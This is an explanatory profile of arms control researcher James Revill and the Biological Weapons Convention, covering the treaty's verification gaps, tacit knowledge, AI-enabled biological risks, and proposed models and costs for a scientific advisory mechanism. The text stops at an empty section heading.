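# James Revill on the Biological Weapons Convention and governing AI-enabled biological risks

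## James Revill, UNIDIR and the treaty he studies

James Revill is an arms control researcher who heads the weapons of mass destruction and space security programmes at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. His main subject is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons (toxins are poisons that living things produce). The treaty has no standing body of experts to tell governments what new science means for the ban, and no agreed system for checking whether countries comply. Revill has written about these two large gaps for about fifteen years.

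Artificial intelligence makes both gaps a bigger problem because it is changing what biologists can do and how fast they can do it. But Revill's main subject is the treaty. The University of Sussex's list of his selected publications, which runs to 2022, has dozens of titles on biological and chemical weapons and none that mentions AI.

### What the treaty bans and how it runs

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing the number of States Parties (countries bound by the treaty) to 190, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

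Article I defines the ban by purpose, not by a list of forbidden germs. A State Party may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for medical, protective or other peaceful ends. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* explains that it is meant to make the ban comprehensive while leaving legitimate biology alone. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a flask of anthrax bacteria that would be unlawful in a weapons programme. The article covers agents whatever their origin or method of production, so the ban applies to an organism built from synthetic DNA, or a toxin that an AI model helped to design, without any change to the text.

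This definition keeps the treaty up to date, but it is also one of the reasons compliance is so hard to check, because a flask looks the same in a legitimate laboratory as in a weapons programme. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, explained the difficulty in UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a paper Revill commented on in draft. Biological agents occur in nature and reproduce, so inspectors cannot keep accounts of them as they can for nuclear material. The equipment and skills for a weapons programme are also spread across many ordinary fields of science.

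Five other articles matter for what follows:

- Article IV obliges each State Party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its own territory, through legislation or other national measures.
- Article VI lets a State Party that suspects a breach complain to the UN Security Council, and obliges all of them to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.
- Article VII promises assistance to a State Party if the Council decides that a violation has exposed it to danger.
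- Article X commits States Parties to cooperate in the peaceful uses of biology and to avoid hampering one another's development.
- Article XII provides for a conference to review how the treaty is working, taking new science and technology into account.

The route through the Security Council is weak because each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. Britain's 1969 draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate allegations of use, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision during negotiations. In 2022, Russia became the first country to use Article VI, with allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its request for an investigation. Article V offers a softer route, obliging States Parties to consult one another about problems. Cuba used it in 1997 to accuse the United States of spreading a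 crop pest. The meeting that followed let everyone state their views, and most delegations were content with how it went, but it reached no verdict.

States Parties take collective decisions at the Review Conference, which meets about every five years and works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others want. Between conferences, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a secretariat of a few people within the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in Geneva, organises meetings and circulates documents. It has no inspectors and no mandate to judge what governments send it.

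Governments mostly send yearly declarations called confidence-building measures (CBMs), which the Second Review Conference introduced in 1986 as a stopgap until something stronger was in place. The forms cover biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons work. Filling them in is a political commitment, but figures that Lentzos reproduced for UNIDIR show that no more than half of the States Parties did so in any year up to 2018.

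### The failed protocol and the Working Group

Governments knowingly left verification out of the treaty. British ministers argued in 1968 that verification in the usual sense was impossible for biology, and proposed more limited substitutes, which the superpowers then weakened. Suspicions about the Soviet Union and Iraq revived the question after the Cold War. In 1991, the Third Review Conference asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. VEREX assessed 21 possible measures and concluded that none would be enough alone, though some combinations could help.

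In September 1994 a Special Conference turned this into a negotiation. It created an Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument that would strengthen the treaty's effectiveness and improve its implementation. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2025) reproduces part of the mandate. Countries that wanted verification got "possible verification measures" on the agenda, and in return several members of the Non-Aligned Movement got measures on peaceful cooperation under Article X. The same bargain comes up in nearly every later attempt to strengthen the treaty.

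The talks ran for more than six years and produced a long draft protocol providing for declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the text would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. At the Fifth Review Conference that December, the United States also proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the meeting broke up without agreement. States Parties reconvened a year later and settled for yearly discussions of narrower topics, such as national laws and disease surveillance. Borrie's *The Limits of Modest Progress*, written just before the next Review Conference in 2006, credited this programme with rebuilding some confidence in the process.

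Verification did not have its own official forum again until December 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up the Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention, which is open to all States Parties. Its mandate covers seven topics: cooperation under Article X, scientific and technological developments, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, assistance under Article VII, and the treaty's organisation and finances. The group was to develop specific measures, including legally binding ones, by the end of 2025 if possible and in any case before the Tenth Review Conference. The Ninth Review Conference also decided to develop a mechanism for reviewing science and technology and another for cooperation. Both of Revill's gaps were therefore under discussion at the same time. SIPRI records that the group moved from debating concepts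 to drafting text in 2025, but a procedural deadlock then kept it from adopting a substantive report.

### From Bradford to Geneva

Revill's doctorate, which the University of Bradford awarded in 2010, covers the years just after the collapse. Revill (2011), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention 2001-2006*, asked whether the yearly meetings had strengthened the treaty and scored them on compliance, development, institutions and research. He found that national legislation and laboratory security had improved considerably and that views on disease surveillance had converged. Other parts of the compliance debate remained "deeply divisive", and biodefence, where permitted and forbidden work are hardest to tell apart, had been conspicuously absent from the discussions. He concluded that progress had been cautious and that there was too little evidence to call it major.

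Malcolm Dando of Bradford, with whom Revill wrote his first papers, has been less patient. In 2025, he and Simon Whitby found it hard to avoid concluding that two decades had been wasted. The two judgments are compatible because they cover different periods, but they reflect different temperaments. Revill has tended to take small steps seriously. His 2018 paper *'Muddling through' in the Biological & Toxin Weapons Convention* traces how power shaped the treaty from the 1960s on, and draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that policy usually advances by small adjustments to what already exists. This seems a fair description of a treaty that runs on consensus, but whether it is also good advice depends on how fast the science moves.

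During and after his doctorate, Revill held research fellowships at the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre and the Landau Network–Centro Volta, an Italian science and security organisation, and consulted for UNIDIR, according to his University of Sussex profile. He then became a research fellow at the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, where his publications begin around 2012. His work at Sussex included research with Catherine Jefferson on tacit knowledge (the practical skill that written instructions do not convey), a study of peer review between governments that UNIDIR published in 2013, a 2016 report to the European Union on the consultation rules in Article V, and a book on improvised explosive devices. From 2020 he published further reports with UNIDIR, including a 2021 study of scientific review and several papers on verification. UNIDIR's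 staff profile now lists him as Head of the WMD and Space Security Programmes. He also wrote the chapter on the Working Group in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*.

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations, funded by voluntary contributions. Norway paid for the series that included Lentzos's paper, and a philanthropic organisation called Effective Giving funded two reports on verification in 2024. The 2019 paper carries a notice that its views are the author's own and not necessarily those of the UN, UNIDIR or its sponsors. Revill can therefore publish arguments that no government has cleared, but his proposals are not UN policy, and he has no part in the decisions States Parties make.

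The position probably also affects how he writes. An institute that needs donors, and needs diplomats from rival countries to attend its meetings, has good reason to avoid looking like a campaigner. In 2017, writing for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, Revill proposed an incremental approach to compliance. His UNIDIR papers more often set out several options. He and Maria Garzon Maceda wrote *Options for Article X* in 2022, and in 2024 he wrote *Possible Models of BWC Verification*, which UNIDIR's *Chemical and biological weapons* listing describes as a primer. A companion UNIDIR report, which Revill did not write, sets side by side the answers that experts from India, Canada, Russia and the United States gave to the same three questions about verification. Readers have to infer Revill's own preferences from which options he treats at length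 and which objections he answers.

His two programmes are among five at the institute. The other three cover conventional weapons, security and technology, and what UNIDIR calls integrated approaches. A separate Centre of Excellence deals with AI, peace and security. UNIDIR's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page also points to technical briefs on emerging technologies and the BWC, and to a database of national laws that implement the treaty.

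### An oath for biologists

Revill's earliest published work on biological weapons was about scientists. In 2005, when the States Parties' yearly topic was codes of conduct, the Bradford centre issued a briefing paper, Dando and Revill's *Raising Awareness*, which proposed a Hippocratic oath for the life sciences. In a 2006 journal version, *A Hippocratic Oath for life sciences*, Revill and Dando argued that an oath modelled on the one for doctors could help educate researchers about dual-use research, meaning research done for peaceful ends whose results could also be used to cause harm.

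Revill and Dando made a modest claim for the oath, presenting it as a way of teaching. It also suits the treaty, because the treaty's rules depend on purpose, and the people best placed to notice a change of purpose are often those doing the work. They can object only if they know that a rule exists. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, cites research in countries as different as the United Kingdom, Kenya, Argentina and Ukraine in which practising life scientists knew little about the BWC or about how others might misuse their results. An oath at graduation would at least introduce every new biologist to the subject, and a university could adopt one without waiting for consensus in Geneva.

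An oath could not stop anyone who meant harm. No inspector checks that people keep it, and breaking it carries no penalty unless an employer or professional body adds one. It would have been weakest against the worst violation on record, the Soviet programme, which continued after the treaty entered into force and which Russia acknowledged in its 1992 declaration. Scientists in a secret state programme work under orders, and may well believe that their side is only defending itself. A biologists' oath also would not cover a software engineer who trains AI models on biological data but has never taken a biology class. States Parties took a similar view of voluntary codes in 2005, agreeing that they could contribute significantly "in conjunction with other measures including national legislation", according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a civil society network that monitors the treaty.

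Scientists have also been reluctant to make formal promises. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes discussions that the Swiss Academy of Sciences held with more than 40 representatives of most of the country's academic life science institutions. Participants thought a formal code of conduct was too restrictive but warmly welcomed education and awareness-raising, and the academy produced a brochure instead. The discussions covered only one country, and the participants had agreed to come and talk about misuse, so less engaged scientists may be even harder to persuade.

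Revill's own work also moved from the oath towards courses. He and Giulio Mancini wrote a 2008 working paper on teaching biosecurity to the next generation of life scientists. A 2010 chapter discussed how to measure whether such teaching has any effect, and in 2012 he and six colleagues published lessons from courses in Austria, Italy, Pakistan and Sweden. A test can show that students know more about the treaty after a course than before it, but it is much harder to find out whether any of them will later refuse a project or report a colleague, because the occasions are rare and mostly private.

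Revill doubted early on that education was a complete answer. In *Life scientists and the need for a culture of responsibility*, Revill and Dando (2008) accepted that biologists needed more teaching about biological weapons, then asked what should come after it. They drew a comparison with the Cold War movement against nuclear weapons, to which networks of scientists had contributed much more than education. The comparison is a little generous to biologists, because nuclear physicists had built the bomb and governments needed their advice, whereas few biologists have worked on a weapon or think they have a stake in arms control.

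Nearly two decades after the oath paper, Revill's institute published a report on the subject by another author. Opatowski (2025), in *Biorisk Governance*, sets out seven approaches to biosecurity education, drawn from past and present initiatives, and a roadmap for building the subject into life science teaching. This is a more institutional idea than an oath, which is taken once and relies on individual conscience. Teaching in the curriculum is repeated every year and does not depend on a keen lecturer staying in post, but universities have to find the hours and people able to teach it. The report's view of what education can achieve is close to the oath paper's, since UNIDIR presents education as one of several approaches that work in combination. The diagnosis has hardly changed either. In its summary, UNIDIR still describes a prevailing lack of awareness among life scientists and a topic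 that teaching often overlooks, which suggests that twenty years of voluntary encouragement have not been enough to make biosecurity a normal part of a biologist's training.

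## How AI and new science change the risk of biological weapons

A biologist's training also matters to the treaty because it passes on practical skill along with facts and rules, and anyone who wants to make a biological weapon needs that skill. Revill has long argued that people who assess the threat pay too little attention to practical skill. His argument now bears directly on AI, because a chatbot can give a beginner expert information but can't give them the skill to carry out the work.

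### The skill that instructions leave out

In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, Revill and Jefferson (2014) argued that fear of bioterrorism came partly from a view of modern biology that often left out tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing a task and working beside others. For example, an experienced technician may see that a cell culture is unhealthy without being able to explain how. Revill and Jefferson concluded that ignoring these skills makes it harder to understand why past weapons programmes struggled, and can distort assessments of the threat from newer biotechnology.

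They found, though, that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of the barrier posed by skill. For instance, a video can show movements that a written protocol leaves out.

Revill presented a discussion paper on the subject in Geneva in December 2012. It drew on the sociologist Harry Collins, who distinguished several kinds of tacit knowledge, including knowledge that people could write down but never have, physical skills such as riding a bicycle, and knowledge that belongs to a group and its habits of working together. A chatbot can supply much of the first kind, since a user can ask why a procedure failed and get a list of likely causes. It is less help with manual skill, although advice based on photographs might speed up practice. It probably helps least with keeping a team together for years.

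Cold War history gives the argument some support. In *COVID, Choices and a Darker Biological Weapons Future?*, Revill and Borrie recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union invested heavily in biological weapons but struggled to make ones that worked in varied environmental conditions, let alone ones of strategic use. They called making a weapon with predictable, significant effects "a complex feat", and distinguished it from crude attempts to spread disease. They also thought advances in the life sciences might improve on Cold War weapons or produce a more targetable generation. The Cold War programmes lacked modern gene editing and cheap DNA synthesis, so their failures are weaker evidence about what a well-funded state could do today.

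### What Revill and his co-authors expected in 2020

Revill returned to the subject with two researchers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In *Advances in Science and Technology in the Life Sciences* (Warmbrod, Revill and Connell, 2020), they looked about ten years ahead at three groups of technology: tools for reading, writing and editing DNA; nanotechnology; and AI together with the large datasets it uses. They examined these in five fields, from immunology to farming.

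Their strongest evidence was that DNA sequencing had become faster and cheaper. After the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, sequencing the strains took three months and cost several thousand dollars. By 2020, a typical microbiologist could sequence a genome of the same size in an afternoon for about $200. Cheaper sequencing helps investigators trace an outbreak, but it also gives more people the data they would need to misuse a microbe.

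Warmbrod and colleagues gave AI only about two pages of their report and treated it mainly as a way of finding patterns in very large datasets. They expected it to help investigators recognise engineered organisms, but worried that automation would reduce human oversight. They also warned that machine learning applied to proteins could identify toxins, or bioregulators (chemicals that control the body's own functions), that someone might use for hostile ends. Other entries were less specific. In a matrix of possible consequences, the box for AI and neuroscience reads "mind control", and the report doesn't explain how AI would achieve it.

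The warning about proteins has held up well, since experts meeting four years later identified the same capability as the most immediate concern. The report doesn't cover AI that can explain laboratory work to a beginner, which has since become a large part of the debate. That omission is understandable, because the report was published in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

Warmbrod and colleagues still thought that a significant biological weapon would probably take "considerable resources and expertise". This is close to Revill's older argument, but they do not develop it in the report or explain which expertise would matter most. They also relay other scholars' concern that cheap gene editing would attract states and groups with limited resources. Both claims can be true, because low prices may attract people who then fail to produce a weapon.

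### Where AI could help, stage by stage

A weapons effort has to find information, choose or design an agent, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and deliver it. Two kinds of AI can help with different steps. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can explain, plan and write software. Biological design tools are trained on biological data to predict or design molecules such as proteins. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) discuss the two separately in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on American biosecurity, which makes sense because their users differ. A beginner can use a chatbot, but a design tool is most useful to someone who already knows what to ask of it and how to test the result.

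Much of the expert discussion comes from an exercise in Trieste in February 2024, where 38 participants from 32 countries rehearsed how a scientific advisory body for the treaty might handle AI. *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), a report by the InterAcademy Partnership, records their discussion without making recommendations. The partnership is a network of more than 150 national and regional academies of science, engineering and medicine.

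General-purpose models most obviously help people find and understand information. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham told the meeting that AI can efficiently gather technical material and summarise it in plain language for non-specialists. Much of that material was already public, so the added risk depends on how much more a person could do with a chatbot than with a search engine.

At the design stage, participants considered AI-enabled protein design immediately relevant to the treaty, because a tool that designs medicines might also design toxins. They noted that such tools searched a narrow range of possibilities and did not scale up to whole viruses or microbes. They also thought models could not arrive at new research questions by reasoning, but expected some of these limits to ease. The judgement about research questions has dated quickly, since AI models have now produced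 original results in mathematics. Unlike a mathematical proof, however, a designed protein cannot be confirmed on paper, because it has to work in a living thing.

Revill and Jefferson's argument applies most directly to laboratory work. The Trieste participants stressed that AI produces digital outputs, and that turning these into a physical substance takes laboratories, equipment and technically proficient people. Robots could do some of the handling, but the participants pointed out that people must program and maintain them, so automation replaces one skill with another. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could let a person hire the skill. The *2020 Innovations Dialogue Conference Report* (Anand, 2020) summarises a UNIDIR conference that covered these laboratories.

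Purchases of materials or services can be controlled, because a supplier can check the order and the customer. Warmbrod and colleagues reported that members of an industry consortium screened orders for synthetic DNA, but that the consortium included only about 80 per cent of providers. By August 2026, according to UNIDIR (2026), the biosecurity organisation IBBIS was offering providers an open-source tool to screen orders for risky sequences.

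Production and delivery depend more on engineering and organisation. Warmbrod and colleagues noted that machine learning already helps legitimate biotechnology companies with manufacturing, and thought that drug delivery research could in theory offer insight into spreading harmful materials. AI might therefore help at these stages too. A weapons programme would still have to coordinate many people and processes in secret, without the outside help that an ordinary company can hire.

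*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article on Georgetown University's international affairs journal site, argues that threat assessments overrate explicit knowledge and underrate tacit knowledge, integration across stages and the building of durable organisations. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters which stage AI improves. Suppose someone has a 90 per cent chance of finding the right information and a 5 per cent chance of getting through the laboratory work. If nothing else changes, perfect information raises the overall chance of success only from 4.5 to 5 per cent, while doubling the chance in the laboratory raises it to 9 per cent. The same reasoning applies whenever a project must pass every stage.

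AI can also be used for disinformation, which requires no laboratory. The Trieste participants called targeted disinformation a tangible challenge, and imagined research papers with false data that would mislead governments about a biological threat. Fabricated evidence could also make it harder to identify who was behind an attack. Because the treaty has no inspectors to establish the facts, disinformation may be a more immediate problem than a newly designed germ. The participants knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI, and part of their discussion was about the risk that attention to AI would divert preparation from more probable, traditional threats.

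### The evidence of 2026

Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested the argument about skill. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology tasks in a real laboratory, where one group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group had a somewhat higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

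Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems at first to take the opposite view. Its safety report *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, the one for non-novel weapons. The higher threshold is for novel weapons.

Both can be true, partly because the models are more than a year apart. Hong and colleagues also measured only whether complete beginners finished a set of laboratory tasks. A model could fail to change that result and still give serious help with information, planning or troubleshooting, especially to someone with some training. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. "No significant difference" here means that the trial did not detect an effect, which does not show that there was none.

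The two documents also serve different purposes. A scientist reporting a trial needs good evidence before announcing an effect, but a company has to choose safeguards before it has such evidence, and wrongly dismissing a danger could do far more harm than wrongly assuming one. Anthropic's decision does not prove that anyone could build a weapon with Claude's help. A trial of mid-2025 models is also a poor reason to worry less about models from late 2026.

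In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

On this evidence, Revill and Jefferson were right that information alone does not make a beginner competent, at least with the AI of 2025. How long this will remain true is much less certain. They had already seen technology erode some kinds of tacit knowledge, and a beginner can learn more from an AI model that can analyze a failed experiment and suggest a fix than from any technology they could have examined in 2014.

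The argument is also least reassuring about governments, the parties the BWC binds. A state can recruit experienced biologists and give them years to learn. AI might help a state programme mainly by improving its designs or speeding up its work, and a trial with novices cannot measure either effect.

### What Revill has said about AI, and what UNIDIR has organised

Revill's main published statement on AI seems to be the short 2020 section he wrote with two co-authors. Digital Watch, a digital policy site, has a summary of a later session on AI and the treaty that attributes several remarks to him. The summary is a poor basis for describing his position because an AI system generated it from a recording, the site does not guarantee its accuracy, and it is unclear whether he was giving his own opinions or reporting a group's discussion.

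The Trieste report names a chair, four vice-chairs, two rapporteurs, a science adviser and three presenters, and Revill is none of them. His connection to the exercise is indirect. The InterAcademy Partnership refers readers to UNIDIR's 2021 study of scientific review for the type of advisory body it was simulating. The report's conclusions about AI should therefore be attributed to the participants.

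UNIDIR has since done more work on AI, mostly through other people. It and the treaty's Implementation Support Unit run online briefings for diplomats, called the *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention*. A November 2025 session on design tools, UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025), had speakers from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND Europe, SynBio Africa and University College Cork. They covered what the tools could do, how people might misuse them and how governments were responding.

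The February 2026 session, UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), moved on to general-purpose models. Speakers from the European Union's AI Office, the Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI and the University of Cambridge discussed how to oversee risky AI while protecting the peaceful cooperation that Article X promises. Clarissa Rios Rojas of the Implementation Support Unit moderated both sessions, and Revill was not listed as a speaker at either. The choice of speakers suggests the organisers now see AI regulators and AI policy groups as part of the treaty's audience, which a decade earlier was largely diplomats and biologists.

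Article X is also why the treaty's members are unlikely to agree on broad restrictions. A design tool that a wealthy country regards as dangerous may be one that a poorer country wants for vaccines or crops. The Risk Index Observatory, run by the American research organisation RAND and featured at a UNIDIR event in August 2026, grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk, so that governments can notice the most dangerous capabilities early without imposing blanket limits on responsible research. Such an index needs frequent revision. It also rates the tool, whereas the treaty defines a weapon by the user's purpose, so a high grade can justify closer attention but cannot show that anyone has broken the rules.

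On 25 November 2026 UNIDIR posted *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, an article credited to Mariami Khotcholava. It discusses AI-enabled risks alongside threats to agriculture and materiel (military equipment and supplies), and calls for measures that cover the full range. Warmbrod and colleagues had also included crops and livestock in their survey. AI tests that consider only human disease would miss part of what the treaty forbids.

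### Toxins and the overlap between two treaties

New science also blurs the line between biological and chemical weapons, as biology merges with chemistry, computing and engineering in a trend specialists call convergence. Toxins are the clearest example. They fall under the BWC because living things make them, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 because they are poisonous chemicals. Both treaties ban using toxins as weapons or possessing them for that purpose, but allow peaceful work with them.

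The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, receives declarations from governments and sends inspectors to check them. The BWC has no inspectors. Both the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention cover ricin and saxitoxin, two toxins on the chemical treaty's most tightly controlled list. If a laboratory grows a bacterium that makes a toxin, both treaties cover the toxin, but only the BWC covers the bacterium.

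The BWC has no inspectors, and those of the Chemical Weapons Convention fill only part of that gap. AI adds to the problem. Someone who used an AI design tool to create a new toxin as a weapon would break both treaties, but routine chemical inspections rely heavily on lists and declared sites, and a newly designed molecule would not be on any list.

Revill worked on this overlap well before the current interest in AI. The University of Sussex lists a 2016 report he wrote with Brett Edwards on a decade of synthetic biology under both treaties, and a conference paper, *Fraying at the seams?*, from the same year. In the 2020 report, he and his co-authors described convergence as a major driver of change in the life sciences. They held that no new development falls outside the BWC's definition of a biological weapon, and they did not propose merging the treaties or rewriting their definitions.

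Warmbrod and colleagues worried about how new science would affect the rest of the treaty. For example, many states use export controls to meet their duty under Article III not to pass on the means of making weapons, but these controls were designed for physical goods and are hard to apply to digital biological data. But better sequencing could provide evidence for investigating an alleged breach, and faster medical responses could reduce the harm from an attack. They concluded that States Parties needed to monitor the life sciences, and suggested in-depth analysis and exchange during and between the treaty's meetings.

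## How the treaty could get regular scientific advice

When Warmbrod and colleagues called for closer monitoring in 2020, States Parties already followed the science through Review Conferences and, between them, a yearly Meeting of Experts on science and technology. The yearly meetings were too shallow, and the Review Conferences were too slow for a fast-moving field. ChatGPT, for example, came out in the week the Ninth Review Conference opened in 2022, and the Tenth is not due until 2027.

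In *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2021), Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli looked for a better way to review science and technology for the treaty. They cited complaints that the InterAcademy Partnership had collected in 2016 about earlier expert meetings. The complaints were that governments fixed the topics five years in advance, non-specialists did too much of the talking, and specific questions from governments went unanswered. It was also hard to get visiting scientists to explain what their work meant for the treaty.

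The idea of a standing body was old by then. Argentina proposed periodic evaluation of the science in 1980, the Soviet Union and two allies asked for a group of scientific experts in 1986, and the European Union suggested an advisory panel in 2001. None of the proposals won consensus. Meanwhile, by the study's count, the number of countries where researchers published articles on biotechnology rose from 31 in 1990 to 113 in 2018. Revill had written about scientific review himself, in a 2011 paper with Caitriona McLeish.

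### What governments wanted

The study was a joint project of UNIDIR, the ISU and the German government, which had proposed an advisory body in 2019. Revill and colleagues compared 20 existing bodies, from NATO's science board to the advisers of the UN climate convention. They also interviewed 19 people with experience of such work, reviewed past BWC proposals and surveyed the States Parties. Of the 183 governments then in the treaty, 42 replied: 17 from the Western Group, 7 from Eastern Europe and 18 from the Non-Aligned Movement and other states. A few first sent conflicting answers from different departments, and the researchers asked each for a single reply.

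Of the 42 governments that answered the survey, 39 called a review mechanism essential or important. Revill and colleagues describe the survey as illustrative, but even that may overstate its value, because governments that answer a voluntary survey about scientific advice are probably keener on it than the 141 that did not. Under the consensus rule, one firm opponent can also block a mechanism that 39 governments support, and because the survey was anonymous, the published results do not identify the opponents.

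Respondents disagreed about what the advice was for. All 41 who answered the question wanted it to cover risks from new science, and 38 thought it important or essential to cover compliance. But 16 of 17 non-aligned respondents also thought it important or essential to cover cooperation under Article X, compared with 7 of 16 Western respondents. One government might therefore want experts reviewing AI protein design to warn about weapons, while another might want them to explain how its laboratories could get the tools.

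Respondents also disagreed about who should take part, with 23 favoring limited membership and 12 favoring some form of open-ended membership. The division cut across the usual blocs. Russia had proposed a committee of 20 experts, and Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden a forum of 21, while the United States and Britain wanted every State Party to be able to nominate someone. Sweden had also backed open membership three years before it co-sponsored the 21-member forum. That suggests a compromise is possible, although one respondent treated open participation as a right of all States Parties.

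### Three designs and what they would cost

Revill and colleagues turned these preferences into three models. The limited-participation model loosely follows the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. States Parties would nominate 20 to 30 experts, who would serve for at most two three-year terms and elect their own leaders. The Review Conference would choose the topics, and the chairs of the treaty's annual meetings, helped by the ISU, could consider others between conferences. The experts would meet in Geneva for a week to discuss the science and for three more days to draft a technical report. The report would be for diplomats in Geneva and technical experts in national governments, and would include recommendations where appropriate. A stable group would learn what its readers need. But a group this size cannot cover all the relevant science,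 so it would need temporary working groups or a roster of outside specialists.

Under the open-ended model, any State Party could send one or two experts and pay for them, with sponsorship for some from poorer countries. The Review Conference would set a general mandate. Individual governments could submit questions to the chair of the yearly Meeting of States Parties, who would work out with the ISU and the body's leaders which ones science could usefully answer. The experts would meet for one week a year and finish their report online. The report, written for States Parties and their technical experts, would again include recommendations where appropriate. This model would bring in more specialisms, but the participants would change over time, and newcomers to the treaty could find it hard to write recommendations that governments could use.

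The hybrid model uses both approaches in sequence. Nominated experts and some invited outsiders would hold a week-long open meeting, perhaps alongside a scientific conference. A rapporteur from the ISU would write a factual report and send it to all States Parties and to a committee of 20 experts. The chair of the Meeting of States Parties would select the committee from government nominees. The committee would turn the report into short briefings and, where appropriate, recommendations, which its leaders would present at the Meeting of States Parties. The study does not specify who would set the hybrid's questions, which is odd because it discusses that problem at length elsewhere.

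The yearly estimates, in US dollars, break down as follows:

| Item | Limited | Open-ended | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to the one-week meeting | 93,000 (25 experts) | 82,400 (20 experts) | 77,400 (20 experts) |
| Travel to the three-day meeting (25 experts) | 73,150 | none | 73,150 |
| Two members presenting the results | none | none | 4,858 |
| Meeting rooms | 6,160 | 3,850 | 6,160 |
| Translation | 44,200 | 44,200 | 49,725 |
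| One new ISU post | 188,580 | 188,580 | 188,580 |
| **Total** | **405,090** | **319,030** | **399,873** |

The new post is the largest single item in each model and takes 47 per cent of the hybrid's budget. Most of the rest is travel. The hybrid's travel figures have two small faults. The committee is described as having 20 members, but the budget pays for 25 to attend the three-day meeting. At the same rate per head, 20 people would cost $58,520, a saving of $14,630. The week-long trip for 20 experts is also $5,000 cheaper than the same trip in the open-ended model, with no explanation. Correcting both would bring the hybrid's total to $390,243. More seriously, none of the three totals includes interpretation.

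Revill and colleagues argued that many governments would pay less than $100 a year for the hybrid. Each State Party's assessed contribution is a set share of the treaty's common costs. The hybrid would cost $399,873 a year, so a state with a share below about 0.025 per cent would pay less than $100. A state with a 1 per cent share would pay about $4,000, and one with 10 per cent about $40,000. These are small sums for a government, so cost alone is a weak reason to refuse. The Working Group has since discussed payment plans for States Parties that are three or more years behind, so collecting the money on time may be harder.

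### Why some governments objected

The few respondents who gave a science mechanism low priority said that scientific review was not justified while the treaty had no verification, or that it should wait for an institution to carry out Article X. Both reasons make sense as bargaining positions, because Western governments were the most likely in the survey to call a science mechanism essential, and a government that agrees to one early has less to trade for what it wants. Neither is a good argument about science, since advice on a new AI tool would be useful with or without inspectors.

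The study concluded that a mechanism was unlikely to win consensus at the Ninth Review Conference "unless it forms part of a wider package" reflecting all States Parties' interests. The 1994 negotiations rested on a similar trade between verification and cooperation. The study also urged governments to prepare early, citing *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review Conference*, a 2021 UNIDIR guide that Revill wrote with John Borrie, Richard Lennane and E. Saunders.

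Another worry is that governments would send experts to defend national positions. One interviewee said that a large open meeting "can look like a political endeavour" because countries send whom they want. Closed membership only partly solves this problem. Revill and colleagues cite research which found that some members of the chemical weapons board had very close relationships with their national delegations. In the survey, 31 of 39 respondents favoured telling experts to stick to technical matters, but only 24 favoured declarations of competing interests, which might embarrass a government's nominee.

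The chemical weapons board also depends on its organisation's Director-General, who typically gives it specific questions and passes its answers to governments. Even so, one observer said the board had once been a "dumping ground" for awkward issues presented as technical ones. Without a Director-General, the BWC needs another way to turn political worries into questions that scientists can answer.

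### The hybrid in the Working Group's draft

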